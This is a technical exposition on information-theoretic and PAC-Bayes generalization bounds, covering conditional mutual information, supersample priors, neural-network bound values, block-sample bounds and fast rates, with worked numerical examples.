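Suppose each example z is a unit vector in d dimensions whose entries have random signs, and the loss of w is −⟨w, z⟩ + ‖w‖²/2. The mean of the training vectors minimizes the training loss. Its inner product with a training vector is about 1/n and with a held-out vector about 0, each with a random spread of about 1/√(nd). If d = 64n, the difference is eight standard deviations, so an observer can identify nearly every training example and the KL term is close to its ceiling. Yet the generalization gap is only about 1/n, or 0.0001 for n = 10,000.

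*An Accuracy-Information Tradeoff for Loss-Difference Conditional Mutual Information* proves that every accurate learner has this problem when learning linear predictors with a smooth convex loss, such as the logistic loss, in a dimension at least proportional to n. Let ε now be the learner's excess loss, the amount by which its expected population loss exceeds the best possible. Suppose a learner achieves excess loss ε on every distribution in a certain family with about as few examples as the task allows, which is of order 1/ε² without a regulariser and 1/ε with a quadratic one. Then, on at least one distribution in the family, the differences between the two losses in each pair carry information of order n bits about the selector bits, even though the gap, as noted earlier, is at most of order 1/√n.

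The theorem is limited to "at least one distribution" because a learner that always returns the best parameters for one particular distribution is perfectly accurate on that distribution and reveals nothing about its training data.

The mismatch arises because the bound allows for loss differences as large as 1, while their typical size is only ε. Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation τ to the loss differences still leaves information of order n/(1 + (τ/ε)²) bits, so it helps only if τ is much larger than ε. Dividing by the typical size instead of the range gives a bound of the right order, but it is no better than a bound that uses no information measure.

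The paper also surveys earlier lower bounds. In 2023 Livni proved one for the mutual information between the model and the training set, but left the conditional version open. Attias and colleagues settled that version in 2024 for learners that are accurate with high probability. They showed that for linear losses the CMI is at least of order 1/ε², the same order as the number of examples needed for the task. Their proof requires a dimension of about n²·log n. In 2025 Voitovych and colleagues showed that, in a dimension only slightly above n, an observer can trace a constant fraction of any accurate learner's training examples with few false alarms.

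These results concern average information, but they also have consequences for individual data sets because the KL term never exceeds n·log 2. If the CMI is c·n, the KL term is at least c·n/2 with probability at least c/(2·log 2), and the main term is then at least √c. For example, if the learner reveals half a bit per pair on average, the main term is above 0.58 for at least a quarter of data sets.

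### Replacing the marginal posterior

Computing the marginal posterior exactly requires one training run for each of the 2ⁿ possible halves of the supersample, which is about a million runs for n = 20 and a 3,011-digit number for n = 10,000. In practice, one replaces the marginal posterior with a computable prior Q(W|Z̃).

By the identity in the first section, replacing the marginal posterior P(W|Z̃) with Q raises the KL term by KL( P(W|Z̃) ‖ Q ) on average over the bits. The increase is the average of log( P(W|Z̃) / Q(W) ), which depends on the bits only through W, and averaging the distribution of W over the bits gives the marginal posterior.

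For a single draw, another prior can give a smaller KL term than the marginal posterior. In the majority-vote example from the first section, the marginal posterior gives a KL term of 1.39 nats for output 0 and 0.29 nats for output 1. A uniform prior over the two outputs gives 0.69 nats in both cases. Its average KL term is 0.13 nats larger, but its worst case is half as large.

For neural networks the usual choice is Gaussian. Train the network on the half that the coins picked, then add independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every weight. The conditional posterior is a normal distribution centred on the trained weights. If the prior is a normal distribution with the same σ and centre w₀, the KL term is

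‖ trained weights − w₀ ‖² / (2σ²).

The best centre on average is the mean of the trained weights over all possible halves. A few runs are enough to estimate this mean. Each of the k runs trains on a half chosen by fresh coin flips, and the estimate is the average of the resulting weights. With this estimate as the centre, the expected KL term is (1 + 1/k) times its value with the exact mean, so with ten runs it is 10% larger.

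To keep the KL term small, the noise has to be large compared with the effect of the training set on the weights. For a KL term of 100 nats, the trained weights must lie within about 14σ of the prior's centre. In a network with 471,000 weights, the noise itself moves the weight vector by about 690σ, almost fifty times as far. If the network cannot tolerate so much noise, its training loss rises. A smaller σ keeps the training loss low but increases the KL term. The KL term can exceed n·log 2 here because the prior is a single normal distribution, which does not contain the conditional posterior with weight 2⁻ⁿ.

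The KL term can also be bounded when training is noisy, as in Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with Gaussian noise added at every step. The KL divergence for the final weights is at most the sum of the divergences for the individual steps, and Haghifam and colleagues let the prior for each step depend on all earlier weights. The early steps gradually reveal which examples are in use, so the prior predicts later steps better and they add less to the sum. Their bounds hold on average, and they also let the prior depend on all but m of the selector bits, which leaves only 2ᵐ possible training sets. If the prior in a high-probability bound gets the same bits, the theorem covers only the gap on the m remaining pairs, with m in place of n.

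### Measuring information through the losses

The proof of the main theorem uses W only through gap(W), which depends only on the 2n losses of W on the supersample. The theorem therefore still holds if the KL term uses the distribution of these losses instead of the distribution of the weights. Steinke and Zakynthinou call the averaged version of this new KL term evaluated CMI, and Hellström and Durisi proved the high-probability version in 2022, with the same constants as before.

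Losses are a function of predictions, and predictions are a function of weights. By the data-processing inequality, the KL divergence for the losses is therefore at most the one for the predictions, which is at most the one for the weights. For example, if a deterministic network classifies all 2n examples correctly whichever half it trains on, its KL term is n·log 2 when computed from the weights and zero when computed from the losses.

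The counting argument also becomes simpler, because it only has to count tables of losses. A class with VC dimension d can label 2n inputs in at most (2en/d)ᵈ ways, so with probability at least 1 − δ the KL term is at most

d·log(2en/d) + log(1/δ).

For d = 10 and n = 10,000, the first part is 86 nats. This applies to every learner in the class, including one that encodes its data in the digits of a threshold. Hellström and Durisi state the result for any number of labels, using the Natarajan dimension, a generalisation of the VC dimension. With ten labels and the same dimension and n, the first part increases from 86 to 124 nats.

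With a KL term of 1 nat, n = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, the loss-based bound on the gap is about 0.13. Hellström and Durisi compare this with a bound by Grünwald and colleagues, which gives 2.89 for the same inputs because of its large constants.

Using losses does not avoid the lower bounds, though. The argument for learners with zero training error depends only on which examples the learner gets wrong, and the 2026 accuracy–information result is directly about loss differences.

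Estimating the KL divergence for a whole table of losses is also hard. In their experiments, Hellström and Durisi used an average bound that needs only the information about one pair at a time. They drew 5 supersamples and trained a convolutional network to distinguish the handwritten digits 4 and 9 on 30 random halves of each. Thirty runs give a rough estimate for one pair, because its two losses have only a few possible values. For the whole table, 30 runs would probably give 30 different tables, and a naive estimate of the KL term would then be log 30 ≈ 3.4 nats, whatever its true value. The pairwise quantities also cannot replace the full KL term. Hellström and Durisi point out that high-probability bounds based on them are typically loose, and one contains a constant that does not shrink with n and grows like 1/δ.

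### Values for neural networks

Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy published the best-known early values in 2017, using an ordinary PAC-Bayes bound without a supersample. They trained a network to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9 in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with 55,000 training examples. The network had one hidden layer of 600 units and about 471,000 weights, and the prior was a Gaussian centred on its random initial weights. After training, they added Gaussian noise to the weights and adjusted the centre and size of the noise to minimise the bound, which holds with probability 96.5%.

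| Labels | KL divergence (nats) | Training error | Test error | Bound on the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 5,144 | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.161 |
| Random | 201,131 | 0.112 | 0.503 | above 1 |

The bound for true labels is far from vacuous but almost five times the test error. With random labels, the KL divergence is more than five times n·log 2 (about 38,000 nats here). A prior chosen without the data can give a much larger KL divergence than the maximum possible when the marginal posterior is the prior.

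The 0.161 bound comes from the binary-KL form, which is tighter when the training error is low. With the same KL divergence, the ordinary square-root bound gives 0.24, and the supersample bound gives about 0.46 even before the held-out correction. To match 0.161, a supersample prior would have to lower the KL term to about 480 nats, less than a tenth of its current value.

Hellström and Durisi tried such priors in their 2020 paper on fast rates, with neural networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. They approximated the marginal posterior, added Gaussian noise to the trained weights and evaluated PAC-Bayes and single-draw bounds. Both kinds were nonvacuous and comparable to earlier results for similar networks. The bounds improved as n grew, so the KL term grew more slowly than n. Their fast-rate bounds should be much tighter than their square-root bounds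 when the information per example is small, but the two were close, so Hellström and Durisi infer that the KL term grew only slightly more slowly than n.

Data splitting is the main alternative to the supersample. One trains a first network on part of the data, centres the prior on it, continues training on all the data and evaluates the bound on the part not used for the first network. *Tighter risk certificates for neural networks* (2020) reports nonvacuous bounds obtained this way, with 50% or 70% of the data reserved for the prior. They are tight for MNIST and looser for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Splitting 2n examples in half keeps the smaller factor of an ordinary PAC-Bayes bound and still allows training on all of them, so here too the supersample gives a tighter bound only if its prior makes the KL term several times smaller.

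*Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (2025) again uses MNIST and CIFAR-10 with δ = 0.025 and Gaussian priors with a standard deviation of 0.02 to 0.08 per weight. At those standard deviations, a KL term of 100 nats lets the whole weight vector move only 0.28 to 1.13 from the prior's centre. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways* (2026) still finds the best bounds for neural networks significantly weaker than the estimate from an ordinary test set.

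## Why average information does not give a high-probability bound

The conditional KL term varies between data sets. The high-probability bound uses its value on the data actually drawn, whereas average bounds use its mean, the CMI. If only the mean is known, a high-probability bound must allow for data sets on which the KL term is far larger, so it depends on 1/δ instead of log(1/δ).

### From the KL term to its mean

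By Markov's inequality, the KL term exceeds CMI/(δ/2) with probability at most δ/2. For a λ chosen in advance, the inequality that links the gap to the KL term also fails with probability at most δ/2. By the union bound, with probability at least 1 − δ over the supersample and the bits,

E[gap(W)] ≤ √( (2/n)·( CMI/(δ/2) + log(2/δ) ) ), with W drawn from the conditional posterior.

The right-hand side contains only constants, so it has no log √n term. Hellström and Durisi prove this bound. Bassily and colleagues earlier proved a counterpart with I(W; S) for ordinary training sets.

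With a CMI of 100 nats, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the right side of the CMI bound is 0.895. If the KL term on the data drawn is also 100 nats, the main term of the realised bound is 0.147. The CMI bound is vacuous at δ = 0.04, whereas the realised bound is only 0.149 at δ = 0.001. An uneven split of δ helps more here than in earlier sections. Giving Markov's inequality 0.049975 of the 0.05 lowers the CMI bound to 0.634, which is still more than four times the realised bound's main term of 0.147.

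Much of this penalty is unavoidable. Suppose there are two equally likely labels and a learner checks its first training example. If that example falls in a region of probability 1/70, the learner memorises its training set and guesses at random on other inputs. Otherwise it always predicts one fixed label. When it memorises, the KL term is n·log 2, or 6,931 nats for n = 10,000, and the gap is about 1/2. The CMI is about 6,931/70, or 99 nats.

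The gap is therefore about 1/2 on 1.4% of data sets. At δ = 0.01, no valid bound that depends only on n, δ and the CMI can be much below 1/2 for this learner, but replacing the KL term in the realised bound with the CMI would give 0.147, which is too small. The Markov bound with an even split is 1.67 at δ = 1/70, so a better proof could improve it by at most a factor of about three at that confidence level. With δ = 0.05, the realised bound is about 0.04 on the 98.6% of data sets where the learner does not memorise, and 1.18 on the rest.

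Whether the CMI bound counts as a high-probability bound depends on the definition. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024), like Hellström and Durisi, uses the term only for bounds that depend on log(1/δ), but notes that it is also commonly used for bounds whose failure probability only has to approach zero as n grows. The CMI bound can meet this looser definition, for instance when the CMI stays constant.

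### Higher moments and maximal leakage

Markov's inequality gives more if one knows a higher moment of the KL term. Applied to KLᵗ, it replaces CMI/(δ/2) in the bound with

( E[KLᵗ] )^(1/t) / (δ/2)^(1/t).

The dependence on δ weakens from 1/δ to 1/δ^(1/t), but the moment in the numerator grows with t unless the KL term is constant. For n = 10,000, the next table compares the occasional memoriser with a learner whose KL term is 100 nats on every data set.

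| Moment t | KL always 100, δ = 0.05 | KL always 100, δ = 0.001 | Occasional memoriser, δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.895 | 6.32 | 0.890 |
| 2 | 0.357 | 0.947 | 1.02 |
| 4 | 0.226 | 0.368 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.172 | 0.210 | 1.15 |
| no limit | 0.144 | 0.147 | 1.18 |

When the KL term is constant, using higher moments avoids nearly all of the loss from using the mean. For the memoriser, higher moments give a worse bound than the mean, because the rare data sets with 6,931 nats dominate a high moment. The bound in the last row uses the largest possible KL term and depends on δ only through log(2/δ). The limits "for every draw" in the previous section, such as 99 nats for compression to ten examples, are limits on this largest value.

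Conditional maximal leakage achieves the same logarithmic dependence with a quantity that is often smaller than the worst case. When the possible outputs are countable, it is

max over supersamples of log( Σ_w maxᵤ P(w|Z̃, U = u) ).

For a deterministic learner, the sum equals the number of possible outputs. The majority vote over three labels has two possible outputs, so its leakage is log 2. A learner that publishes one randomly chosen training example has 2n possible outputs, each with probability at most 1/n, and its leakage is also log 2. Counting its outputs would instead give log(2n), or 9.9 nats for n = 10,000.

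Hellström and Durisi bound the gap of a single trained model by √( (2/n)·(leakage + log(2/δ)) ). They obtain it as a limiting case of a family of bounds based on α-mutual information, in which log(1/δ) is multiplied by α/(α − 1). This factor is 2 for α = 2 and approaches 1 as α grows, where the information measure becomes the leakage. As α approaches 1, the measure approaches ordinary mutual information, but the factor grows without limit and the bound becomes vacuous. Leakage, however, can be large even when memorisation is rare. The occasional memoriser has a leakage of n·log 2 because it memorises whatever the coins select on some supersamples.

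### One trained model instead of a posterior

The bounds with the KL term concern the gap averaged over the posterior. For one trained model, the KL term gives way to the information density

i(W) = log( P(W|Z̃,U) / P(W|Z̃) ),

the log-ratio from the first section, evaluated at the W that training returned. The proof is shorter than the one for the posterior average. For a fixed hypothesis, the mean of exp((n−1)·gap²/2) over the bits is at most √n, so the same holds when W comes from the marginal posterior. Reweighting from the marginal to the conditional posterior divides by their ratio, which is exp(i(W)):

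E[ exp( (n−1)·gap(W)²/2 − i(W) ) ] ≤ √n,

where the average now runs over the supersample, the bits and the trained W. Markov's inequality then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ over all three,

| gap(W) | ≤ √( (2·i(W) + 2·log(√n/δ)) / (n − 1) ).

This is the form in Hellström and Durisi's correction notice. The proof needs neither Donsker–Varadhan nor Jensen's inequality because it doesn't average over W before applying Markov's inequality.

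How much i(W) differs from its posterior mean, the KL term, depends on the algorithm. For a deterministic learner the two are equal. Suppose instead that the posterior is a Gaussian around the trained weights and the prior is a Gaussian with the same spread, as in the neural-network bounds of the previous section. If i(W) is computed with that prior in place of the marginal posterior, it is normally distributed with mean KL and variance 2·KL. When the KL term is 100 nats, i(W) has a standard deviation of 14 nats, so it stays below 123 nats in 95% of draws. In those draws, the bound rises from 0.147 to at most 0.162.

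The information density can be far from the KL term when an algorithm occasionally behaves very differently. The mixture in the derivation section, which trained hard in only 1% of its runs, had a KL term of about 50 nats. Its information density is close to zero after an ordinary run and about 4,995 nats after a hard-trained one, roughly a hundred times the KL term. With δ = 0.05, the single-draw bound is 0.039 after an ordinary run and just above 1 after a hard-trained one.

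No algorithm can do much worse than the mixture. The density i(W) falls below −t with probability at most e^(−t), so its negative part has a mean of at most 1. Its positive part then has a mean of at most KL + 1, and by Markov's inequality i(W) reaches a value x with probability at most (KL + 1)/x. For x = 5,000 and a KL term of 50, this bound is 1.02%, and the mixture reaches 5,000 with probability 1%.

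A bound that does not depend on the data can again use moments. In Hellström and Durisi (2020), in *Generalization Error Bounds via mth Central Moments of the Information Density*, and in the supersample version that followed, the mean enters undivided and only the spread around it pays for small δ:

gap(W) ≤ √( (2/n)·( CMI + Mₜ/(δ/2)^(1/t) + log(2/δ) ) ),

where Mₜ is the t-th root of the t-th central moment of i(W). If every data set gives the Gaussian case above with 100 nats, M₂ is 14.1 and the bound is 0.197.

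The whole tail of i(W) gives a tighter result. For any threshold γ, a large gap can occur in two ways. Either i(W) exceeds γ, or the gap is large while the conditional posterior gives W at most e^γ times its marginal probability. The probability of the second case is at most e^γ times the probability of a large gap when W is independent of the bits, which is at most 2·exp(−n·ε²/2) for a gap above ε. Setting the sum to δ and solving for ε gives

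| gap(W) | ≤ √( (2/n)·( γ + log( 2/(δ − P(i(W) ≥ γ)) ) ) ).

In the Gaussian case with γ = 128 nats, the density exceeds γ with probability 2.4% and the bound is 0.163. A lower γ makes the first term smaller but uses up more of δ, because the density is more likely to exceed γ.

If only the mean is known, the bound again depends on 1/δ. The data-processing inequality gives a single-draw bound with (CMI + H(δ))/δ + log 2 in the inner bracket, where H(δ) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability δ. For a CMI of 100 nats and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.633, almost the same as the Markov bound with the uneven split. *Strengthened Information-theoretic Bounds on the Generalization Error* (2019) likewise bounds the probability of any undesirable event using its probability under independence and a measure of dependence, such as mutual information or maximal leakage.

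### Information in blocks of the training set

For average bounds there is a way to make the information term itself much smaller, which is to measure it on parts of the training set. Frey, Zhu and Gastpar (2026), in *Block-Sample MAC-Bayes Generalization Bounds*, return to the ordinary setting without a supersample and cut S into blocks S₁, …, S_J of m examples each. P(W|Sⱼ) is the distribution of W for someone who knows only block j. The algorithm still trains on all n examples, and the distribution averages over the other blocks. For losses between 0 and 1 and a prior Q that does not depend on the data,

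E[gen(W, S)] ≤ √( (1/(2n)) · Σⱼ E[ KL( P(W|Sⱼ) ‖ Q ) ] ).

The paper prints 1/(4n), but the last step of its proof, Pinsker's inequality, gives 1/(2n). The paper's separate bound for sub-Gaussian losses also gives 1/(2n). The bound is an ordinary average bound when there is one block, and it is close to Bu, Zou and Veeravalli's 2020 individual-sample bound when each block contains one example.

The best block size depends on the prior. The sum of expected divergences equals

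Σⱼ I(W; Sⱼ) + J · KL( P(W) ‖ Q ),

where P(W) is the distribution of W averaged over all training sets. Because the examples are independent, cutting the blocks more finely never increases the first part. The second part charges for a mismatched prior once per block. Single examples are therefore best if Q = P(W), and larger blocks can be better otherwise.

Frey and colleagues illustrate the gain with the learner from the first section that outputs the mean of n numbers, for normal data with variance 1 and a squared loss capped at 1. Its ordinary KL divergence is infinite with probability 1 for every prior, because a prior can give positive probability to at most countably many means. In the supersample setting, the divergence is finite but equals n·log 2, which is no more useful than an infinite value.

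Someone who knows only m of the examples still faces the randomness of the other n − m. P(W|Sⱼ) is then a normal distribution with variance (n − m)/n². Against a normal prior with the true mean and the same variance, its expected divergence is m/(2(n − m)). Adding up the n/m blocks and correcting the constant gives

E[gen(W, S)] ≤ 1 / (2·√(n − m)).

For n = 10,000, the bound is 0.0050 with single examples and 0.0071 with two halves. It falls like 1/√n for any block size up to a fixed fraction of the data. The prior uses the true mean, so the bound serves to analyze the learner, but a practitioner could not compute it.

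### A learner that rarely overfits, but badly

Having a finite bound where the ordinary one is infinite makes a high-probability version attractive. Theorem 2 of the paper rules out a good one. It considers guarantees of the form

gap ≤ Aₙ + Bₙ·f(1/δ) with probability at least 1 − δ, for every δ,

where the gap is the generalization error averaged over the posterior, Aₙ tends to zero and f never decreases. For any block size with m/n tending to zero, there is a learning problem in which the average block bound vanishes like 1/√n, but every such guarantee fails for large n if Bₙ shrinks faster than 1/f(n·log n). With f = log, this means that Bₙ cannot shrink faster than about 1/log n. In an ordinary PAC-Bayes bound it shrinks like 1/n.

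The proof constructs the learner explicitly.

1. Each example is one of K = 3n·log n symbols, all equally likely. A hypothesis assigns each symbol a loss of 0 or 1.
2. The first m training examples act as a trigger, which fires with probability 1/(n·log n).
3. If the trigger does not fire, the learner returns the hypothesis with zero loss everywhere, and the gap is zero.
4. If it fires, the learner returns the hypothesis with zero loss on the other n − m training examples and a loss of 1 on every other symbol.

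With n = 10,000 and m = 100, there are about 276,000 symbols, and the trigger fires about once in 92,000 data sets. When it fires, the training loss is at most 0.01 and the population loss is at least 0.96, so the gap is at least 0.95.

The block divergences nevertheless stay small, because no block contains both the trigger and most of the memorised examples. The first block determines whether the learner memorised, but not which symbols it memorised. Each other block contains some of those symbols, but given that block alone, the probability of memorisation is still 1 in 92,000. The proof uses a prior that mixes the harmless hypothesis with random memorising ones. With this prior, the expected divergences sum to about 2.4 nats, and the average bound is about 0.011.

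The occasional memoriser at the start of this section also had a small average but failed badly on rare data sets, which the realised KL term identified. Frey and colleagues show that using the block divergences on the data actually drawn, instead of their expectations, does not solve the problem here. When the trigger fires, these realised divergences still add up to only order log n, about 7 nats in the example. If the usual square-root formula were valid with this sum, it would give a bound of about 0.03 at δ = 0.00001, but a gap of 0.95 occurs with probability slightly above δ. The KL divergence for the whole training set is more than 40,000 nats on the same data, so the ordinary PAC-Bayes bound is vacuous there, consistent with the large gap.

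The construction does not need m/n to tend to zero. With two blocks of n/2 examples, the trigger can be in one block while the learner memorises the other. The gap is then about 1/2, which still gives the contradiction.

The theorem does not rule out a polynomial dependence on δ. If we compare the two losses with a nonnegative quantity, such as the binary KL divergence, Markov's inequality turns the average block bound into one that grows like 1/δ. The blocks cannot be very small, because the bound for the binary KL divergence contains the term log(2√m)/m, where m is the block size, and this term is 0.69 for single examples. For the normal mean with n = 10,000 and blocks of 5,000, the resulting bound on the gap is 0.10 at δ = 0.05 and 0.74 at δ = 0.001.

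### Single examples and pairs

For blocks of one example, *Formal limitations of sample-wise information-theoretic generalization bounds* (Harutyunyan, Ver Steeg and Galstyan, 2022) rules out even the polynomial versions. It constructs a learner whose output is independent of each training example taken singly, yet whose gap is at least 1/4 in absolute value with probability at least 1/2. These large gaps do not show up in the average because positive and negative gaps cancel.

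Examples are strings of d random bits, and a hypothesis is a partition of all 2ᵈ strings into groups of n. The learner returns a random partition in which its training set is one of the groups. The loss on a string is 0 if its group contains an even number of ones in total and 1 if the number is odd. All training examples share a group, so the training loss is either 0 or 1, with about equal probability. The population loss averages over all groups and is close to 1/2.

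Every string lies in some group, and any group could be the training set given only the partition, so the partition carries no information about any one example. But the partition and a single training example together determine all the other examples. The KL divergence for the whole training set is at least n − 1 nats on nearly every data set, while every quantity based on one example is zero. The construction also works against other divergences, since they are all zero when the two distributions are equal.

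Pairs of examples are enough to bound the mean square of the gap, for a simple reason: squaring a sum of n terms produces products of two terms and nothing higher. For losses between 0 and 1, Harutyunyan and colleagues prove

E[gen(W, S)²] ≤ 1/n + (1/n²) · Σ √( 2·I(W; Zᵢ, Zₖ) ), summed over all i ≠ k.

Markov's inequality then gives a bound on the gap that holds with probability 1 − δ and grows as 1/√δ. For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.045 if the pairs carry no information. It is 0.53 if each pair carries 0.0001 nats, because the square root magnifies small amounts of information.

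In the supersample setting, the information that W carries about one selector bit depends on what else the observer knows. For the partition learner, this information is zero given only the two examples in that bit's pair, so it cannot be used to bound the squared gap. Given the entire supersample, an observer can test which selection of n strings forms a group and so recover all the bits. The information about one bit is then almost log 2, and Harutyunyan and colleagues prove a bound on the squared gap in terms of it.

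They also point out that training loss rarely exceeds population loss in practice. If it never does, the average gap equals the average absolute gap, and single-example information controls both. Markov's inequality then gives a bound that grows like 1/δ. The gap is also never negative for the triggered learner of Frey and colleagues, so this condition alone cannot improve 1/δ to log(1/δ).

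## Where the square root comes from and when it can be removed

The square root comes from the estimate of how much the generalization gap fluctuates for a hypothesis fixed in advance. Bounds on the average error contain it too, so it does not come from requiring high probability. The estimate can be improved when the losses are small, or when the learner is compared with the best available hypothesis.

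### Minimising over λ

Take the Donsker–Varadhan inequality from the derivation section with f(W) = λ·gap(W) and the marginal posterior as Q. Now average it over supersamples and bits as well as over W. The KL term becomes the CMI, and the sub-Gaussian inequality limits the logarithm of the exponential mean to λ²/(2n). The average gap equals the average generalization error, so for every λ > 0

E[gen(W, S)] ≤ ( CMI + λ²/(2n) ) / λ = CMI/λ + λ/(2n).

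The first term falls as λ grows and the second rises. They are equal at λ = √(2n·CMI), where their sum is smallest:

E[gen(W, S)] ≤ √( 2·CMI/n ).

Steinke and Zakynthinou prove this bound, and a negative λ gives the same bound in the other direction. With n = 10,000 and a CMI of 100 nats, the best λ is about 1,414, each term is 0.071, and the bound is 0.141. The CMI is a fixed number, so we can choose the best λ without the difficulty that arises in high-probability bounds.

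The second term is quadratic in λ because a fixed hypothesis has a mean gap of zero and a variance of up to 1/n. Removing the square root requires a comparison of the two losses whose exponential moment stays at or below 1 even when λ is proportional to n. The bound is then just CMI/λ, which is of order CMI/n.

No such comparison works for every learner, since some average gaps are of order √(CMI/n). Suppose the labels are coin flips and a learner picks the best-fitting of a million random labellings. With n = 10,000, the training error of each labelling has mean 1/2 and standard deviation 0.005, and the lowest of the million is about 0.024 below 1/2. The CMI is at most log 1,000,000 ≈ 13.8 nats, so the bound is at most 0.053, about twice the true gap.

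Changing the supersample does not remove the root either. *On Unified and Sharpened CMI Bounds for Generalization Errors* draws n + m examples, trains on n of them and holds out m. If m tends to infinity, the result is the older bound √(I(W; S)/(2n)). If m = 1, it is

E[gen(W, S)] ≤ ((n+1)/n)·√( I(W; J|Z̃)/2 ),

where J is the position of the one example left out and Z̃ stands for the n + 1 examples. There is no 1/n under this root, so the information itself has to shrink. For a bound of 0.141, the model may reveal at most 0.04 nats about J.

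### What high probability adds

An algorithm that always outputs the same hypothesis, regardless of its training set, has zero CMI and zero average generalization gap. If that hypothesis has population error p, its training error still fluctuates from one data set to the next, with a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)/n).

With p = 0.1 and n = 10,000, the standard deviation of the training error is 0.003, and the population error exceeds the training error by more than 0.0049 on about 5% of data sets. With p = 0.5, that threshold rises to 0.0082. A bound on the gap that depends only on n, δ and the KL term must cover both cases, so at δ = 0.05 it cannot be below 0.0082. If p stays constant as n grows, no high-probability bound on the gap can shrink faster than 1/√n.

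The average bound avoids this floor because positive and negative gaps cancel. The floor appears again when the average is over absolute gaps, which removes the cancellation. Steinke and Zakynthinou bound the average absolute gap by √(2·(CMI + log 2)/n), which is 0.012 for the fixed hypothesis with n = 10,000. The true value is 0.004 for p = 0.5.

The difference can be large for a learner that does use its data. *On Unified and Sharpened CMI Bounds* gives the example of a learner that returns the average of n coin flips, with the squared distance to a new flip as its loss. If the coin lands heads with probability p, the average generalization error is exactly 2p(1−p)/n, or 0.000018 for p = 0.1 and n = 10,000. The bound based on the information about single examples gives about 0.005, because the square root of information of order 1/n is of order 1/√n. On any one data set, however, the training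 loss typically differs from the population loss by about 0.0024. A sharper average bound would be much closer to the average error but almost useless for bounding the error on one data set.

### Small losses have small fluctuations

The floor √(p(1−p)/n) disappears as p approaches zero. The bound with the root misses this because it allows every pair of losses to differ by 1. The sub-Gaussian argument gives a finer result if we keep the actual differences. Let v(w) be the average of dᵢ(w)² over the n pairs, where dᵢ(w) is again the difference between the two losses in pair i. For a fixed w, the mean of exp(λ·gap(w) − λ²v(w)/(2n)) over the bits is at most 1. Donsker–Varadhan then gives

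E[gen(W, S)] ≤ CMI/λ + λ·E[v(W)]/(2n).

For losses between 0 and 1, dᵢ² is at most the sum of the two losses, so E[v(W)] is at most the average training loss plus the average population loss. Minimising over λ gives

E[gen(W, S)] ≤ √( 2·(training loss + population loss)·CMI/n ), with both losses averaged.

If the training loss is zero, the population loss stands on both sides. Solving for it gives

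population loss ≤ 2·CMI/n,

which is 0.020 for 100 nats and n = 10,000, compared with 0.141. The root has cancelled because the noise shrinks together with the loss that the bound is about.

### Weighting the training loss

The same effect follows from comparing the population loss with 1 + C times the training loss for some C > 0. Wang and Mao (2023), in *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds from Supersamples*, do this with one loss from each pair. Let Aᵢ be the loss on the first example of pair i. It is a held-out loss if Uᵢ = 1 and a training loss if Uᵢ = 0. The two examples in a pair are interchangeable, so

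E[population loss − (1+C)·training loss] = (1/n) · Σᵢ 2·E[sᵢAᵢ],

where sᵢ = 1 if Uᵢ = 1 and sᵢ = −(1+C) if Uᵢ = 0.

A variable that is +1 or −1 with equal probability is a Rademacher variable. Here sᵢ is a shifted one, with mean −C/2. For a loss A that is independent of the bit, the mean of exp(2ηsᵢA) over the bit is

( exp(2ηA) + exp(−2η(1+C)A) ) / 2.

This is a convex function of A and equals 1 at A = 0. It is therefore at most 1 on the whole interval [0,1] if it is at most 1 at A = 1, which means

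exp(2η) + exp(−2η(1+C)) ≤ 2.

Under this condition there is no second term to balance against the information, and

population loss ≤ (1+C)·training loss + (1/(ηn)) · Σᵢ I(Aᵢ; Uᵢ) ≤ (1+C)·training loss + CMI/(ηn), on average.

With C = 0 the condition fails for every η > 0, so this argument gives no fast rate for the unweighted gap. The next table shows the largest η that satisfies the condition for several values of C, and the bound on the population loss for 100 nats and n = 10,000.

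| C | Largest η | Training loss 0 | Training loss 0.02 | Training loss 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.045 | 0.220 | 0.242 | 0.330 |
| 0.5 | 0.164 | 0.061 | 0.091 | 0.211 |
| 1 | 0.241 | 0.042 | 0.082 | 0.242 |
| 3 | 0.328 | 0.030 | 0.110 | 0.430 |

As C grows, η approaches (log 2)/2 ≈ 0.347 and the bound for zero training loss approaches 0.029. Steinke and Zakynthinou's bound on the population loss, 2·(training loss) + 3·CMI/n, is 0.030 here.

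Using only one loss per pair gives up a factor of 2 if one then replaces the information by the CMI. With both losses, the exponential mean for one pair is a convex function of the two losses, so it is largest at a corner of the unit square. The condition becomes exp(η) + exp(−η(1+C)) ≤ 2, which allows an η twice as large. For C = 1, the bound becomes 2·(training loss) + 2.08·CMI/n.

A single loss also carries less information than a pair, which can make up for the smaller η. Wang and Mao use a single loss because one number is easy to estimate. The difference between the two losses would work just as well for the ordinary gap, but not for a weighted gap, because their difference does not determine both losses.

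For a learner with zero training error, C can be as large as one likes, and the two-loss version gives the bound CMI/(n·log 2), which appeared earlier as a lower limit on the CMI. Here that is 0.0144. Wang and Mao show that an exact equation holds if one measures only the information between each bit and the difference of the two losses in its pair, Δᵢ:

average population error = (1/n) · Σᵢ I(Δᵢ; Uᵢ) / log 2.

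As in the earlier argument for the lower limit, an error in a pair reveals the pair's bit and a pair without errors reveals nothing, so the information is log 2 times the probability of an error.

### Fast rates with high probability

The weighted comparison also works for one data set. Fix C and η in advance so that they satisfy the two-loss condition. For a fixed hypothesis, the mean over the bits of exp(ηn·(held-out loss − (1+C)·training loss)) is at most 1. Donsker–Varadhan and Markov's inequality then give, with probability at least 1 − δ over the supersample and the bits,

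E[held-out loss] ≤ (1+C)·E[training loss] + (KL + log(1/δ))/(ηn), with W drawn from the conditional posterior.

With C = 1, zero training loss, 100 nats, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, this is 0.021.

The result is consistent with the 1/√n lower bound for a fixed hypothesis. The training loss of such a hypothesis fluctuates by about √(p/n), which is at most c·p + 1/(4cn) for any c > 0. The extra weight on the training loss covers the first term, and the second is of order 1/n. If p and c are constant, the bound on the gap contains the constant c·p, so it does not go to zero as n grows. The fast rate applies only to the information term, and it helps only when the training loss is small.

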